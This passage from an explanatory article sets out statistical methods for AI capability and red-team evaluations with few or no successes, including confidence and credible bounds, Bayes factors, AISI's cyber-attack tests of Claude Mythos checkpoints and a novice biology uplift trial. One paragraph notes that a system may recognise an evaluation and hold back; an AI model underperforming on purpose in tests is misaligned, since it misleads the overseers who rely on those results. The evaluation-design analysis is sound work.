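The standard textbook interval is the observed rate θ̂ plus or minus 1.96 × √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n). With no successes, this margin is zero, so the interval collapses to the single value 0%. Bowyer and colleagues found collapsed intervals like this on real benchmarks with 15 and 20 questions.

The **Clopper–Pearson** method avoids this by testing every possible rate against the data. If the true rate is θ, the chance of ten failures is (1 − θ)¹⁰. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects any rate for which that chance is below 5%, and the upper bound is the rate at which it is exactly 5%:

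(1 − θ)¹⁰ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 25.9%.

This is a 95% **confidence bound**, which means that over many evaluations, at least 95% of the bounds calculated this way would be at or above the true rate, whatever that rate is. It doesn't mean that this particular system has a 95% probability of a rate below 26%. A statement of that kind requires a **credible bound**, which depends on a prior. With a uniform prior, ten failures give a Beta(1, 11) posterior, which has 95% of its probability below 24%. If comparable AI systems had succeeded in about a tenth of their attempts, the evaluators might use a Beta(1, 9) prior instead, and the bound would fall to 15%. Confidence and credible intervals are the two-sided versions of these bounds.

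The bounds in the table are one-sided because ruling out a capability requires only an upper bound. A two-sided 95% interval has a higher upper end (31% for Clopper–Pearson) because it allows only 2.5% for error on each side.

| Method | Bound after 0 of 10 | Bound after 1 of 10 | Chance of ten failures at the first bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 26% | 39% | 5% |
| Uniform prior | 24% | 36% | 7% |
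| Wilson | 21% | 35% | 9% |
| Jeffreys prior | 17% | 33% | 15% |
| Beta(1, 9) prior | 15% | 23% | 21% |

The Wilson method uses a normal approximation, like the textbook interval, but calculates the standard error at the rate under test instead of the observed rate. With no successes in n trials, its upper bound is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound.

The last column shows the risk that comes with a smaller upper bound. A system with a true rate just above 15% would fail all ten attempts about one time in five, and evaluators using the Beta(1, 9) prior would report a bound below the true rate. That risk is acceptable if they have good evidence for the prior's assumption that such rates are uncommon.

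For large samples, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the **rule of three**. Taking logarithms of (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − θ) = −2.996, and ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ when θ is small. For 100 attempts the rule gives 3%, compared with an exact 2.95%, but for ten it gives 30%, which is too high because the rate isn't small. To bring the exact bound down to 5%, the evaluators need 59 failures in a row, and for 1% they need 299.

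### The prior behind the Clopper–Pearson bound

The Clopper–Pearson calculation uses no prior, but it gives the same answer as a Bayesian calculation with the improper prior Beta(1, 0). After ten failures, the posterior is Beta(1, 10), and the probability that the success rate exceeds θ is (1 − θ)¹⁰. The chance of ten failures at a success rate of θ is also (1 − θ)¹⁰, so both methods solve the same equation.

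The match holds for any number of successes k below n. Clopper–Pearson finds the rate at which k or fewer successes have a 5% chance. If we differentiate that chance with respect to θ, all but one of the terms cancel, and what remains is

−n! / (k! (n − k − 1)!) × θᵏ (1 − θ)^(n−k−1).

Apart from the minus sign, this is the density of Beta(k + 1, n − k), the posterior from a Beta(1, 0) prior. The chance of k or fewer successes at rate θ therefore equals the posterior probability of a rate above θ.

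The Beta(1, 0) density is proportional to 1/(1 − θ), so it is nearly flat at low rates and rises without limit as θ approaches 100%. This prior effectively removes one failure, which makes the Clopper–Pearson bound after ten failures equal to the uniform-prior bound after nine. The bound is therefore slightly conservative, which suits a rule-out claim, and this matters less as attempts accumulate. The difference between 26% and 24% is also small, so choosing between frequentist and Bayesian methods affects the estimate much less than choosing between a uniform prior and an informed one.

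### Comparing an acceptable rate with a dangerous one

Suppose the evaluators would accept a success rate of 1% and want to know how strongly ten failures favour that rate over a dangerous alternative. At 1%, the probability of ten failures is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. The alternative needs a prior on its success rate, and under a Beta(1, b) prior the probability of n failures is b/(b + n). The table also shows the effect of a single success.

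| Dangerous alternative | Probability of ten failures | BF01 after 0 of 10 | BF01 after 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 9.1% | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 47% | 1.9 | 0.35 |
| Exactly 2% | 82% | 1.1 | 0.55 |

The same ten failures can be fairly good evidence for the acceptable rate of 1% or almost none, depending on the prior under the alternative. The uniform prior puts 74% of its probability on rates above 26%, which ten failures make very unlikely. Much of the support for 1% therefore comes from evidence against high rates that few people may have thought likely in the first place. An alternative of exactly 2% predicts ten failures almost as well as 1% does, so the data can't distinguish them. The Beta(18, 2) prior from earlier, which expects the system to succeed nine times in ten, would give a BF01 of about 1.6 million.

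An evaluator might choose a uniform alternative out of caution, because it gives more weight to high success rates, but in this comparison it leaves the evaluator less worried after ten failures than a Beta(1, 9) alternative would. With even prior odds on the two hypotheses and the uniform alternative, the probability that the success rate is above 5% falls from 47.5% to 5% after ten failures. With the Beta(1, 9) alternative, it falls from 31.5% to only 13%.

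The effect on the estimate is the opposite. Replacing the uniform prior with Beta(1, 9) lowers the upper bound from 24% to 15%, which is more reassuring, but it also lowers BF01 from 9.9 to 1.9, which is less reassuring. Both changes happen because Beta(1, 9) puts more probability on low rates, which lowers the estimate and makes a result with no successes more likely under the dangerous hypothesis. Anyone who describes a uniform prior as "conservative" in a report should therefore specify whether they mean for the upper bound or for the Bayes factor.

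Some of this trouble comes from calling an alternative dangerous when it includes rates below 1%. If "dangerous" means a rate of at least 10%, the evaluators can put a lower bound on BF01 without choosing a prior. Ten failures become less likely as the rate rises, so BF01 is smallest, at 2.6, when the prior puts all its probability on exactly 10%. A uniform prior from 10% to 100% gives 29. The minimum of 2.6 shows that ten failures are weak evidence even against a rate ten times the acceptable one.

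The last column of the first comparison is more worrying, because after one completed attack in ten attempts the evidence is neutral between a 1% rate and the uniform alternative. Reporting only that Bayes factor would suggest that nothing had been learned, even though a system with a 1% rate would complete at least one attack in ten attempts only about 10% of the time. The other two alternatives are now favoured over the 1% rate, by 2.9 to 1 and 1.8 to 1.

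### Who has to prove what

A significance test avoids the prior on the dangerous rates, but its outcome depends on the choice of null, as it did with one success in ten. For the null "the rate is at least 10%", the p-value is the chance of ten failures at a rate of exactly 10%, which is 0.35. For "the rate is at most 1%", the p-value is 1, because every possible result has at least zero successes. The test rejects neither null, so a company would release its system if it may do so unless somebody shows the system to be dangerous, but not if it must first show the system to be safe.

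The second company needs 29 failures in a row to reject a rate of 10% at the 5% level. Even a system with a true rate of 1%, which should pass, has a 25% chance of at least one success in 29 attempts. The evaluators can decide in advance to tolerate one success, but they then need 46 attempts, or 61 to tolerate two. With the 46-attempt plan, the 1% system passes 92% of the time. E-values don't get around the shortage of data, because after ten failures the best possible bet against a rate of 10% would have paid only $2.87 for each dollar staked.

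If the null hypothesis is instead that the success rate is at most 1%, the test can often miss a real capability. Rejecting that hypothesis at the 5% level requires at least two successes in ten trials. A system with a 10% success rate would produce fewer than two 74% of the time and be treated as harmless. The 5% level limits only false alarms, which are less serious here than missed capabilities.

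The evaluators can instead weigh how bad each mistake would be, as before. If releasing a dangerous system is L times as bad as needlessly delaying a harmless one, then with even prior odds BF01 must exceed L to justify release. If L is 5, ten failures would justify release when the alternative is uniform, but not when it is Beta(1, 9). If L is 100, they wouldn't justify it under any of the three alternatives in the table.

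### How many clean results are enough?

Kaur (2026), in the July preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this reasoning to calculate what a safety test can certify when an AI system answers adversarial prompts and produces no harmful output. Kaur, who works at a security firm, claims no new mathematics and traces the bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). The paper contributes a set of sample sizes for such tests.

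Kaur compares a dangerous harm rate p with an acceptable rate of rp, where r is usually one half. After n clean results, the odds shift towards the acceptable rate by a factor of

[(1 − rp)/(1 − p)]ⁿ.

Solving for n gives the number of independent prompts needed:

| Goal | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keep the chance of a clean result at rate p below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
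| Shift the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Shift the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts, is large enough for the first three goals at a rate of 1%. The largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so none is nearly large enough for a rate of 0.01%. If 100,000 independent trials is the practical limit, a result with no successes can't even double the odds when p is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 72,000. Kaur argues that for harms that rare, developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other kinds of evidence.

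Fixing two rates amounts to giving each hypothesis a prior with all its probability at one point, so these sample sizes still depend on priors. The results depend on how far apart the points are. At p = 1%, a tenfold shift takes 458 clean results if the acceptable rate is half of p, 255 if it is a tenth of p, and 2,281 if it is nine tenths. With an acceptable rate of 0.5% and a uniform prior on the dangerous rate, ten clean results would be enough. Kaur's choice is much more cautious, and it lets readers see exactly what the test is meant to distinguish.

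Comparing two fixed rates can also produce odd conclusions. Kaur reports that, at p = 1% and with 520 prompts, finding no harmful outputs carries 1.4 times as much evidence as finding one. But both results favour the lower rate. About five harmful outputs are expected at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%, so a single one favours 0.5% by nearly 7 to 1. Kaur notes this change of direction, but it makes the comparison less useful than it sounds. People who worry about a harmful output usually want to know whether the system can produce it at all, and one reproduced example shows that it can.

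Kaur then drops the assumption that a harm rate depends only on the AI system, since it also depends on how hard the testers try. For illustration, suppose an expert campaign would elicit the harm from a dangerous system 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then shifts the odds ninefold towards the acceptable system, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would instead elicit the harm from an acceptable system 85% of the time, five failed campaigns together shift the odds less than ninefold. To measure the 90% figure, testers need a reference system known to have the capability, and few developers report such a measurement. If the system under test recognises the evaluation and holds back, using the reference system's figure will make the clean result look like stronger evidence than it is.

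### Taking the worst prior

Engineers who certify nuclear protection systems and autonomous vehicles have long had to make claims from tests in which nothing went wrong. In **conservative Bayesian inference**, the assessor specifies only the beliefs that the evidence can justify and leaves the rest of the prior open. The analysis then finds the prior that fits these beliefs and gives the claim the least support. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) applies this method to bounds on a failure rate and to the chance of future operation without failure. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), Bishop and colleagues introduced the method in 2011, and Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao and others extended it to further claims.

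In this field a "failure" is the harmful event, so software that never fails corresponds to an AI system that never completes the attack. In the terms used here, suppose the evaluators have confidence w that the success rate is at most ε, and want to claim that it is at most a larger value b. The worst prior follows from two steps:

1. The share w must lie between 0 and ε, where it supports the claim. It does so least effectively at ε, because that is where a clean result is least likely.
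2. The remaining share, 1 − w, does most damage just above b. There it contradicts the claim while still predicting clean results as well as any rate above b can.

After n failed attempts, the odds in favour of the claim are at least

w/(1 − w) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − b)]ⁿ.

If the evaluators are 50% confident that the rate is at most 1%, ten failures give them at least 72% confidence that it is at most 10%. This minimum rises to 96% if they start out 90% confident and falls to 22% if they start out 10% confident. The method doesn't require them to specify a whole prior, but the result still depends heavily on w, their initial confidence that the rate is at most 1%.

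The second factor in the formula is Kaur's shift in the odds, with b as the dangerous rate and ε as the acceptable one. Kaur's two fixed rates are therefore more defensible than they first appear, because they are the worst-case prior for an evaluator who will state only the probability that the rate is at most ε.

The worst prior for one claim need not be the worst for another, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) emphasise in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They find the worst case for the probability that future runs will all be clean. If the evaluators with 50% confidence in a rate of at most 1% now want to predict ten more failures, the worst prior puts the other half of its probability at a rate of 9.4%, and the predicted chance of ten more failures is 75%. For a hundred more failures, the worst rate drops to 3.8% and the chance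 to 22%. Very high rates barely lower either predicted chance, because the first ten failures have almost ruled them out. Rates close to 1% also barely lower it, so the worst rate lies in between and depends on how far ahead the evaluators want to predict.

These calculations all assume that attempts are independent. Salako and Zhao let the assessor doubt this, and find that further clean results can eventually reduce confidence in the system. In a simplified example, two possibilities are equally likely at the start. In the first, attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success. In the second, there is a 10% chance that the system has found a method that works every time, and a 90% chance that every attempt fails. The probability of the first possibility is 52% after one failure but 29% after a hundred, because a system with a 1% success rate would probably have succeeded at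 least once in a hundred attempts, whereas the second possibility gives a 90% chance of an unbroken run of failures. Salako and Zhao conclude that testing is futile unless the assessor has enough confidence before it starts.

### How often the intervals are right

Statisticians often judge intervals by their **coverage**, the proportion that contain the true value over many data sets. Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage by simulation, drawing 100 true success rates, generating 200 data sets from each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and computing intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%. Textbook intervals contained the true rate too rarely. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data, also had coverage below their stated levels. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals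 with a uniform prior came close to their stated levels even in the small samples, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The Bayesian method had an advantage in this test because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that it used as its prior. This guarantees that its average coverage is right. Among simulated data sets with, say, no successes in ten trials, the true rates follow the posterior exactly, so 95% of them lie inside a 95% credible interval. The test confirms that the calculation works, but doesn't show how the method performs when the prior is wrong.

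In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues tested this by keeping the uniform prior for the analysis but drawing the true rates from distributions concentrated near 50%, 83% and 17%. The Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the samples grew. The pattern was much the same when the true rate was fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%, with 3,000 data sets for each. Because the uniform prior is symmetric between successes and failures, the result for 95% also applies to a rate of 5%.

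Coverage can be worse at lower rates. With ten attempts, the usual two-sided 95% interval from a uniform prior covers a true rate of 5% about 91% of the time and a rate of 2% about 82% of the time. It never covers a rate of 0.1%, because its lower end is 0.23% even after ten failures. Averaging coverage over all rates from 0 to 100% hides this because very low rates are such a small part of that range. A one-sided upper bound never excludes a rate for being too low, which is another reason to use one for a rule-out claim.

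Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more methods while building evalstats, a software package for small evaluations. The simulations used twelve true rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 data sets for each combination of rate and sample size. These are the results for two-sided 95% intervals:

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width (percentage points) |
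|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 21 |
| Jeffreys prior | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20 |
| Another Bayesian interval | 94.9% | 81.0% | 21 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23 |
| Textbook formula | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18 |

Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for samples of 10 to 100. The Jeffreys interval did about as well, and the choice of Wilson was partly to keep to frequentist methods. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for the ten attempts.

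The average coverage in such a study depends on which true rates the designer includes, so that choice works much like a prior. Including more rates near zero would make some methods look better and others worse. The lowest coverage depends less on the designer's choices, and Clopper–Pearson does best on that measure, as its guarantee implies. Its wider intervals are a drawback in ordinary benchmarking. But for a claim that a dangerous capability is absent, a bound that holds at every rate seems worth the small increase from Wilson's 21% to 26%.

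### Repeated attempts are not new tasks

All ten attempts targeted the same simulated network. If the attempts are independent, the 26% bound applies to the success rate on that network. Readers probably want to know about corporate networks in general, and an AI system that always gets stuck on one network might do well on another.

Kher and colleagues make the distinction explicit by giving every prompt its own success rate. Repeated runs narrow the uncertainty about the prompts in the test set, but with independent priors they give no information about any other prompt. The bound also depends on how the evaluators combine the rates. Suppose ten tasks receive ten attempts each and all 100 fail. If every task had the same rate, a uniform prior would give a 95% upper bound of 3% on that rate. With a separate uniform prior for each task, the 95% upper bound on the *largest* of the ten rates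 is 38%, which is the relevant bound for a claim that the system can't do any of the tasks.

To generalise to new tasks, the analyst needs a model of how much rates vary between them. Bowyer and colleagues give each task a rate drawn from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)), where θ is now the average rate over all tasks and a small d means that tasks differ a lot. The correlation between two attempts at the same task is then ρ = 1/(1 + d). After ten failures at one task, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the average rate depends strongly on ρ:

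| Correlation within a task | Upper bound on the average rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 75% |

One failed attempt at each of ten different tasks would give 26% whatever the correlation. The analyst can't estimate ρ from a single task's data, so they have to take it from other evaluations or assume a value.

Survey statisticians often summarise this loss with the **design effect**, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives an effective sample size. For ten attempts with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the effective sample size is 1.8. More attempts at the same task cannot raise the effective sample size above 2. Kaur warns that a bound computed this way is only approximate. With a correlation of 0.1, the bound is 43% instead of 37%.

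Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that only a Bayesian analysis that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. Textbook intervals adjusted for the grouping still had the wrong coverage in small samples. The simulated data again came from the Bayesian method's own model, which favoured it, but its coverage stayed close to right when they changed the distribution of the average rates.

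Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on its language model Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and found four that led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts are independent, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the proportion of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate that matters to them is the proportion of responses that are harmful, which can't be calculated from the published count.

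## Deciding whether one AI system or one group does better

The examples so far compared one unknown success rate with a fixed threshold. Evaluators also want to know whether a new AI system outperforms an old one, or whether people who have access to AI outperform people who don't. Both rates are then unknown, and a Bayesian comparison needs a prior on each, including some view of how similar the two are likely to be. (Figures in this section without a named source are original calculations.)

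### Three successes against six

The three completed attacks in ten attempts came from an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, a version saved partway through development. AISI published the result in April 2026 in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint completed the same 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

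The conditions look comparable. Both checkpoints attacked the same simulated network, which had no active defenders, and had ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. Neither report states whether the software and instructions that turn the model into an agent stayed the same. If they changed, some of any improvement might come from those changes rather than from the newer checkpoint.

**Fisher's exact test** starts from the null hypothesis that the two checkpoints have the same success rate, whatever that rate is. There were nine successes in 20 attempts, and under the null, any nine of the 20 attempts are equally likely to be the successful ones. The newer checkpoint has at least six of the successes in 31,060 of the 167,960 possible choices, a probability of 18.5%. A two-sided test also counts equally lopsided results in favour of the older checkpoint, so the p-value is 0.37. With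 nine successes, the two-sided test would have rejected the null at the 5% level only if one checkpoint had at least eight of them.

For a Bayes factor, let H0 give both checkpoints a single rate with a uniform prior, and let H1 give each checkpoint its own rate, with independent uniform priors. Under H1, each checkpoint is equally likely to have any number of successes from zero to ten, so the probability of this pair of results is 1/11 × 1/11, or 0.83%. Under H0, it is

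120 × 210 × B(10, 12) = 0.71%,

where 120 and 210 are the numbers of orders in which three and six successes can fall among ten attempts. BF10 is therefore about 1.2, which is almost no evidence either way.

Even that small preference for a difference has an odd source. The Bayes factor is the product of two parts, one for the total number of successes and one for how the total divides between the checkpoints:

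- A total of nine has a probability of 8.3% under H1 and 4.8% under H0, which favours H1 by 1.74 to 1. Two independent uniform rates tend to average out near 50%, so H1 expects middling totals.
- Given a total of nine, H1 makes all ten possible splits equally likely, at 10% each. H0 gives the observed split 15%, which favours H0 by 1.5 to 1.

The total is barely relevant to which checkpoint is better, yet it is the only reason the Bayes factor is above 1. The independent priors also imply that learning one checkpoint's rate gives us no information about the other's, which is hard to believe of two versions of the same AI system.

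### A prior on the difference

An analyst can avoid both problems by putting a prior on the difference itself. The usual scale is log-odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), because a difference on this scale can take any value without pushing a rate below 0% or above 100%. Rates of 30% and 60% have odds of 0.43 and 1.5, so their odds ratio is 3.5 and their log-odds differ by 1.25.

Write δ for the newer checkpoint's log-odds minus the older one's. If we take the total of nine as given, as Fisher's test does, the probability that k of the successes belong to the newer checkpoint is

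w(k) × e^(kδ) / Σ w(j) × e^(jδ),

where w(k) is the number of ways to choose k of the newer checkpoint's attempts and 9 − k of the older one's, and the sum runs over all possible values of j. The overall success rate has dropped out, so the analyst needs a prior only on δ. BF10 is this probability at k = 6, averaged over the prior on δ and divided by its value at δ = 0. The table uses normal priors centred on zero.

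| Prior standard deviation of δ | Middle 95% of odds ratios | BF10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 to 2.7 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.14 to 7.1 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.02 to 50 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.00006 to 18,000 | 0.43 |

A very wide prior favours the null, as it did for a single normal mean. But no prior on δ can make the evidence for a difference strong, because BF10 is at most 2.4 even with the whole prior on the best-fitting difference. By the usual normal approximation, detecting a difference between 30% and 60% with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level would take about 42 attempts for each checkpoint.

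For models with more parameters, the **Savage–Dickey density ratio** gives the same kind of Bayes factor from one fit of H1. BF01 is the posterior density of δ at zero divided by its prior density at zero, provided the priors on the other parameters match under both hypotheses. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the density at zero falls from 0.40 in the prior to 0.37 in the posterior, so the data slightly favour a difference. Utrecht University's *Hypothesis testing with Bayes factors* applies the ratio to a binomial model with normal priors on the log-odds scale.

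AISI has a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the older checkpoint never completed and the newer one completed in 3 of 10 attempts. The April report doesn't say how many attempts the older checkpoint had there. If it also had ten, an exact test on both networks together has a two-sided p-value of 0.07, and BF10 with a prior standard deviation of 1 rises from 1.09 to 2.8. The Bayes factor also depends on the assumption that the newer checkpoint's advantage in log-odds is the same on both networks. If that is roughly true, the second network provides more evidence than its three successes suggest.

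### A trial with 153 novices

The same methods apply to groups of people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether access to AI helps novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, worked alone on five tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 77 could use the internet and AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

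Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment, and the scientists who assessed the work didn't know which group it came from. Hong and colleagues registered the primary outcome in advance, which was completing all three tasks of a core sequence. They counted the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as not completing the sequence.

Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A one-sided Fisher's exact test gave a P value of 0.759. Hong and colleagues had registered a z-test, but they replaced it because so few participants had succeeded, and did so before they knew which group was which.

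The P value is the chance that at least four of the nine completions would come from the AI group if AI access made no difference. It exceeds one half because the AI group did slightly worse and the test is only for an improvement. With nine completions in all, at least eight would have had to come from the AI group for the test to reject the null. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the organisation that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants can swing a result like this. With two more completions in the AI group, the risk ratio would have been 1.18.

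### How low completion rates weakened the trial

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher rates. Their power calculation assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. With about 75 participants per group, a one-sided test at the 5% level would then have 90% power. At those rates, the trial should have produced about 45 completions.

The nine it did produce carry far less information, because the precision of a risk ratio depends mostly on the number of successes. The upper end of the 95% interval is 11 times the lower end, whereas it would have been about three times the lower end under the planned rates.

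Hong and colleagues calculate from the internet group's observed rate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect one of 3. So if AI access had doubled the odds of success, the test would probably have missed it. Detecting a doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, with 90% power would take about 350 participants per group.

Outside experts were too optimistic as well. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

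### Why a Bayes factor of 9.8 doesn't show that uplift is absent

A Bayes factor can support a null hypothesis, but how strongly it does so in this trial depends on the priors. With the same uniform priors as for the two checkpoints, BF01 is 9.8, which is positive evidence for no difference on Kass and Raftery's scale. Replacing each uniform prior with Beta(1, 9), whose mean is 10%, lowers BF01 to 2.0, which is very weak evidence.

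The estimates hardly change with the prior. The posterior means for the AI and internet groups are 6.3% and 7.7% with uniform priors, and 5.7% and 7.0% with Beta(1, 9) priors. Under either prior, the probability that the AI group has the higher true rate is a little over a third.

Dividing each Bayes factor into the same two parts as before shows where the disagreement comes from.

| Prior on each rate | From the total of nine | From the split, four to five | BF01 |
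|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.9 | 2.5 | 9.8 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.79 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The evidence from the split is almost identical under both priors. Nearly all the change comes from the total, which doesn't show which group the completions came from. With uniform priors, H1 gives only a 1% chance that both rates are below 10%, because it requires two independent rates to be low, whereas H0 requires only one. The low total therefore counts against H1 just because the tasks were hard. With Beta(1, 9) priors, that chance under H1 rises to 38%, so the total no longer counts against H1.

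The remaining factor of 2.5, from the split, also depends on how large a difference is expected under H1. With a normal prior on the difference in log-odds, and conditional on the total, BF01 is 1.2 for a prior standard deviation of 0.5, 1.7 for 1 and 2.8 for 2. If H1 is restricted to positive effects, as the trial's hypothesis was, BF01 is 2.2 for a standard deviation of 1.

Comparing no effect with specific amounts of uplift is more useful. The data favour no effect by 1.5 to 1 over an odds ratio of 1.5, by 2.4 to 1 over an odds ratio of 2, and by 6.1 to 1 over an odds ratio of 3. The trial therefore provides some evidence against a large effect but little about a modest one. The confidence interval for the risk ratio, which extends to 2.62, supports much the same conclusion without a prior.

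Using the forecasters' predictions as the alternative would be worse than using a uniform prior. If H1 fixed the rates at 12% and 27%, and H0 fixed both at 12%, the data would favour H0 by about 33,000 to 1, because 4 successes in 77 are extremely unlikely at a rate of 27%. Most of that evidence concerns how hard the tasks were. If we keep the odds ratio implied by the forecasts, 2.7, but leave the overall rate open, the data favour no effect by only 4.7 to 1.

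### Borrowing strength from the other tasks

Hong and colleagues also reported results for each of the five tasks, many of which had higher success rates than the core sequence as a whole. The AI group did better on four of the five. The largest gap was on a core task that 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group completed (P = 0.059). Excluding participants who missed too many sessions lowers this P value to 0.025 but gives up some of the protection that random assignment provides. With all participants included, BF10 on that task is about 0.9 under uniform priors, so even this result doesn't settle whether the AI group does better.

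After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a **hierarchical model**, a statistical model in which some of the priors have unknown settings that the data help to estimate. In outline, it has this form:

log-odds of success = difficulty of the task + skill of the participant + effect of AI on the task,

effect of AI on each task ~ Normal(μ, τ²).

Here μ is the average effect across tasks and τ is how much the effect varies between them. If τ were zero, AI would have the same effect on every task, and the analyst could pool all the results. If τ were infinite, results from one task would be no help in estimating the effect on another. Intermediate values give **partial pooling**, in which each task's estimate moves towards the average.

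For a given τ, the estimate for a task is approximately

weight × the task's own result + (1 − weight) × the average,

with weight = τ²/(τ² + s²), where s is the standard error of the task's own result. A noisy result therefore moves further than a precise one. In one of the tasks, 16% of the AI group succeeded and 18% of the internet group, an odds ratio of 0.82. Its log is −0.20, with a standard error of 0.43. If τ is 0.3, the weight is 0.33 and the average is 0.33 on the log scale, so the estimate becomes 0.16, an odds ratio of 1.17. The task on which the AI group did worse now appears to be one where AI helps.

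The table shows the results for several values of τ, calculated from the published success rates. The calculation treats the five tasks as if different people had attempted each one, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow.

| τ | Average odds ratio (95% interval) | 95% interval for a new task | Estimate for the weakest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 (0.97 to 2.0) | 0.97 to 2.0 | 1.40 |
| 0.3 | 1.39 (0.88 to 2.2) | 0.66 to 2.9 | 1.17 |
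| 1 | 1.39 (0.53 to 3.6) | 0.16 to 12 | 0.89 |
| Infinite | None | None | 0.82 |

τ barely affects the average but strongly affects the interval for a new task. Five tasks provide little information about how much effects vary. Their results differ no more than chance alone would produce, yet the data support τ = 0 over τ = 0.6 by only about 4 to 1. The prior on τ therefore matters even when the analyst is estimating an effect rather than comparing hypotheses.

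Hong and colleagues' full model, which also accounts for each participant's skill, gives a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a hypothetical new task of the same kind, the estimate is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The direct comparison for the core sequence gave 0.79. The model's estimate is above 1 because it calculates the chance of completing all three core tasks from participants' results on each task, and those results are mostly better in the AI group.

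Whether that is an improvement depends on **exchangeability**, the assumption that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect AI to help more with one task than with another. The analyst can then treat the tasks like draws from a common population. NIBR, a research arm of the drug company Novartis, uses the same structure to bring earlier trials into the analysis of a new one, and τ again sets how much the analysis borrows from them. Its example code gives τ a half-normal prior with a scale of 1, so the prior probability that τ is above 1 is 32%.

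Exchangeability may not hold in the laboratory trial. The AI systems gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for one task but often gave wrong technical answers for another. The second task had the odds ratio of 0.82, so partial pooling raises the estimate for a task where AI appears from the transcripts to have been less useful. An analyst who had foreseen this could have included the kind of help each task needs in the model. The tasks also weren't separate experiments, since participants had to finish one of them before starting another and could choose how to divide their time.

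Hong and colleagues say their priors are weakly informative and "softly constrain parameters to a reasonable range". The paper gives no widths, so readers have to look for them in the analysis code. Its sensitivity analysis compares four statistical models, with and without partial pooling and with and without participants' skill. The pooled estimates were broadly similar across the models, while those for individual tasks differed. The analysis doesn't show how the result would change with a wider or narrower prior on τ. A short table of results for different priors would have shown this.

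They chose among the four models by leave-one-out cross-validation. Including participants' skill improved the total log score by about 54, a large gain. Partial pooling across tasks improved it by only about 2, so cross-validation provides little reason to prefer pooling. The estimate of 1.42 is for a new task, but the score doesn't test predictions for new tasks, because each left-out observation was one participant's result on one task.

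The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI access would raise the success rate on a new task. This probability describes the direction of the effect and doesn't compare an effect with no effect. If the prior on the effect was symmetric around zero, the data moved the odds of benefit over harm from even to about 5.9 to 1. The same data can still give a Bayes factor close to 1 when a modest benefit is compared with no effect.

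In a separate analysis of the steps within the four tasks after the warm-up, the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 steps. The probability that AI access helped participants get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. But the steps aren't independent. Someone who fails an early step can't complete the later ones, so an early lead for one group tends to persist.

### An effect too large for the prior to matter

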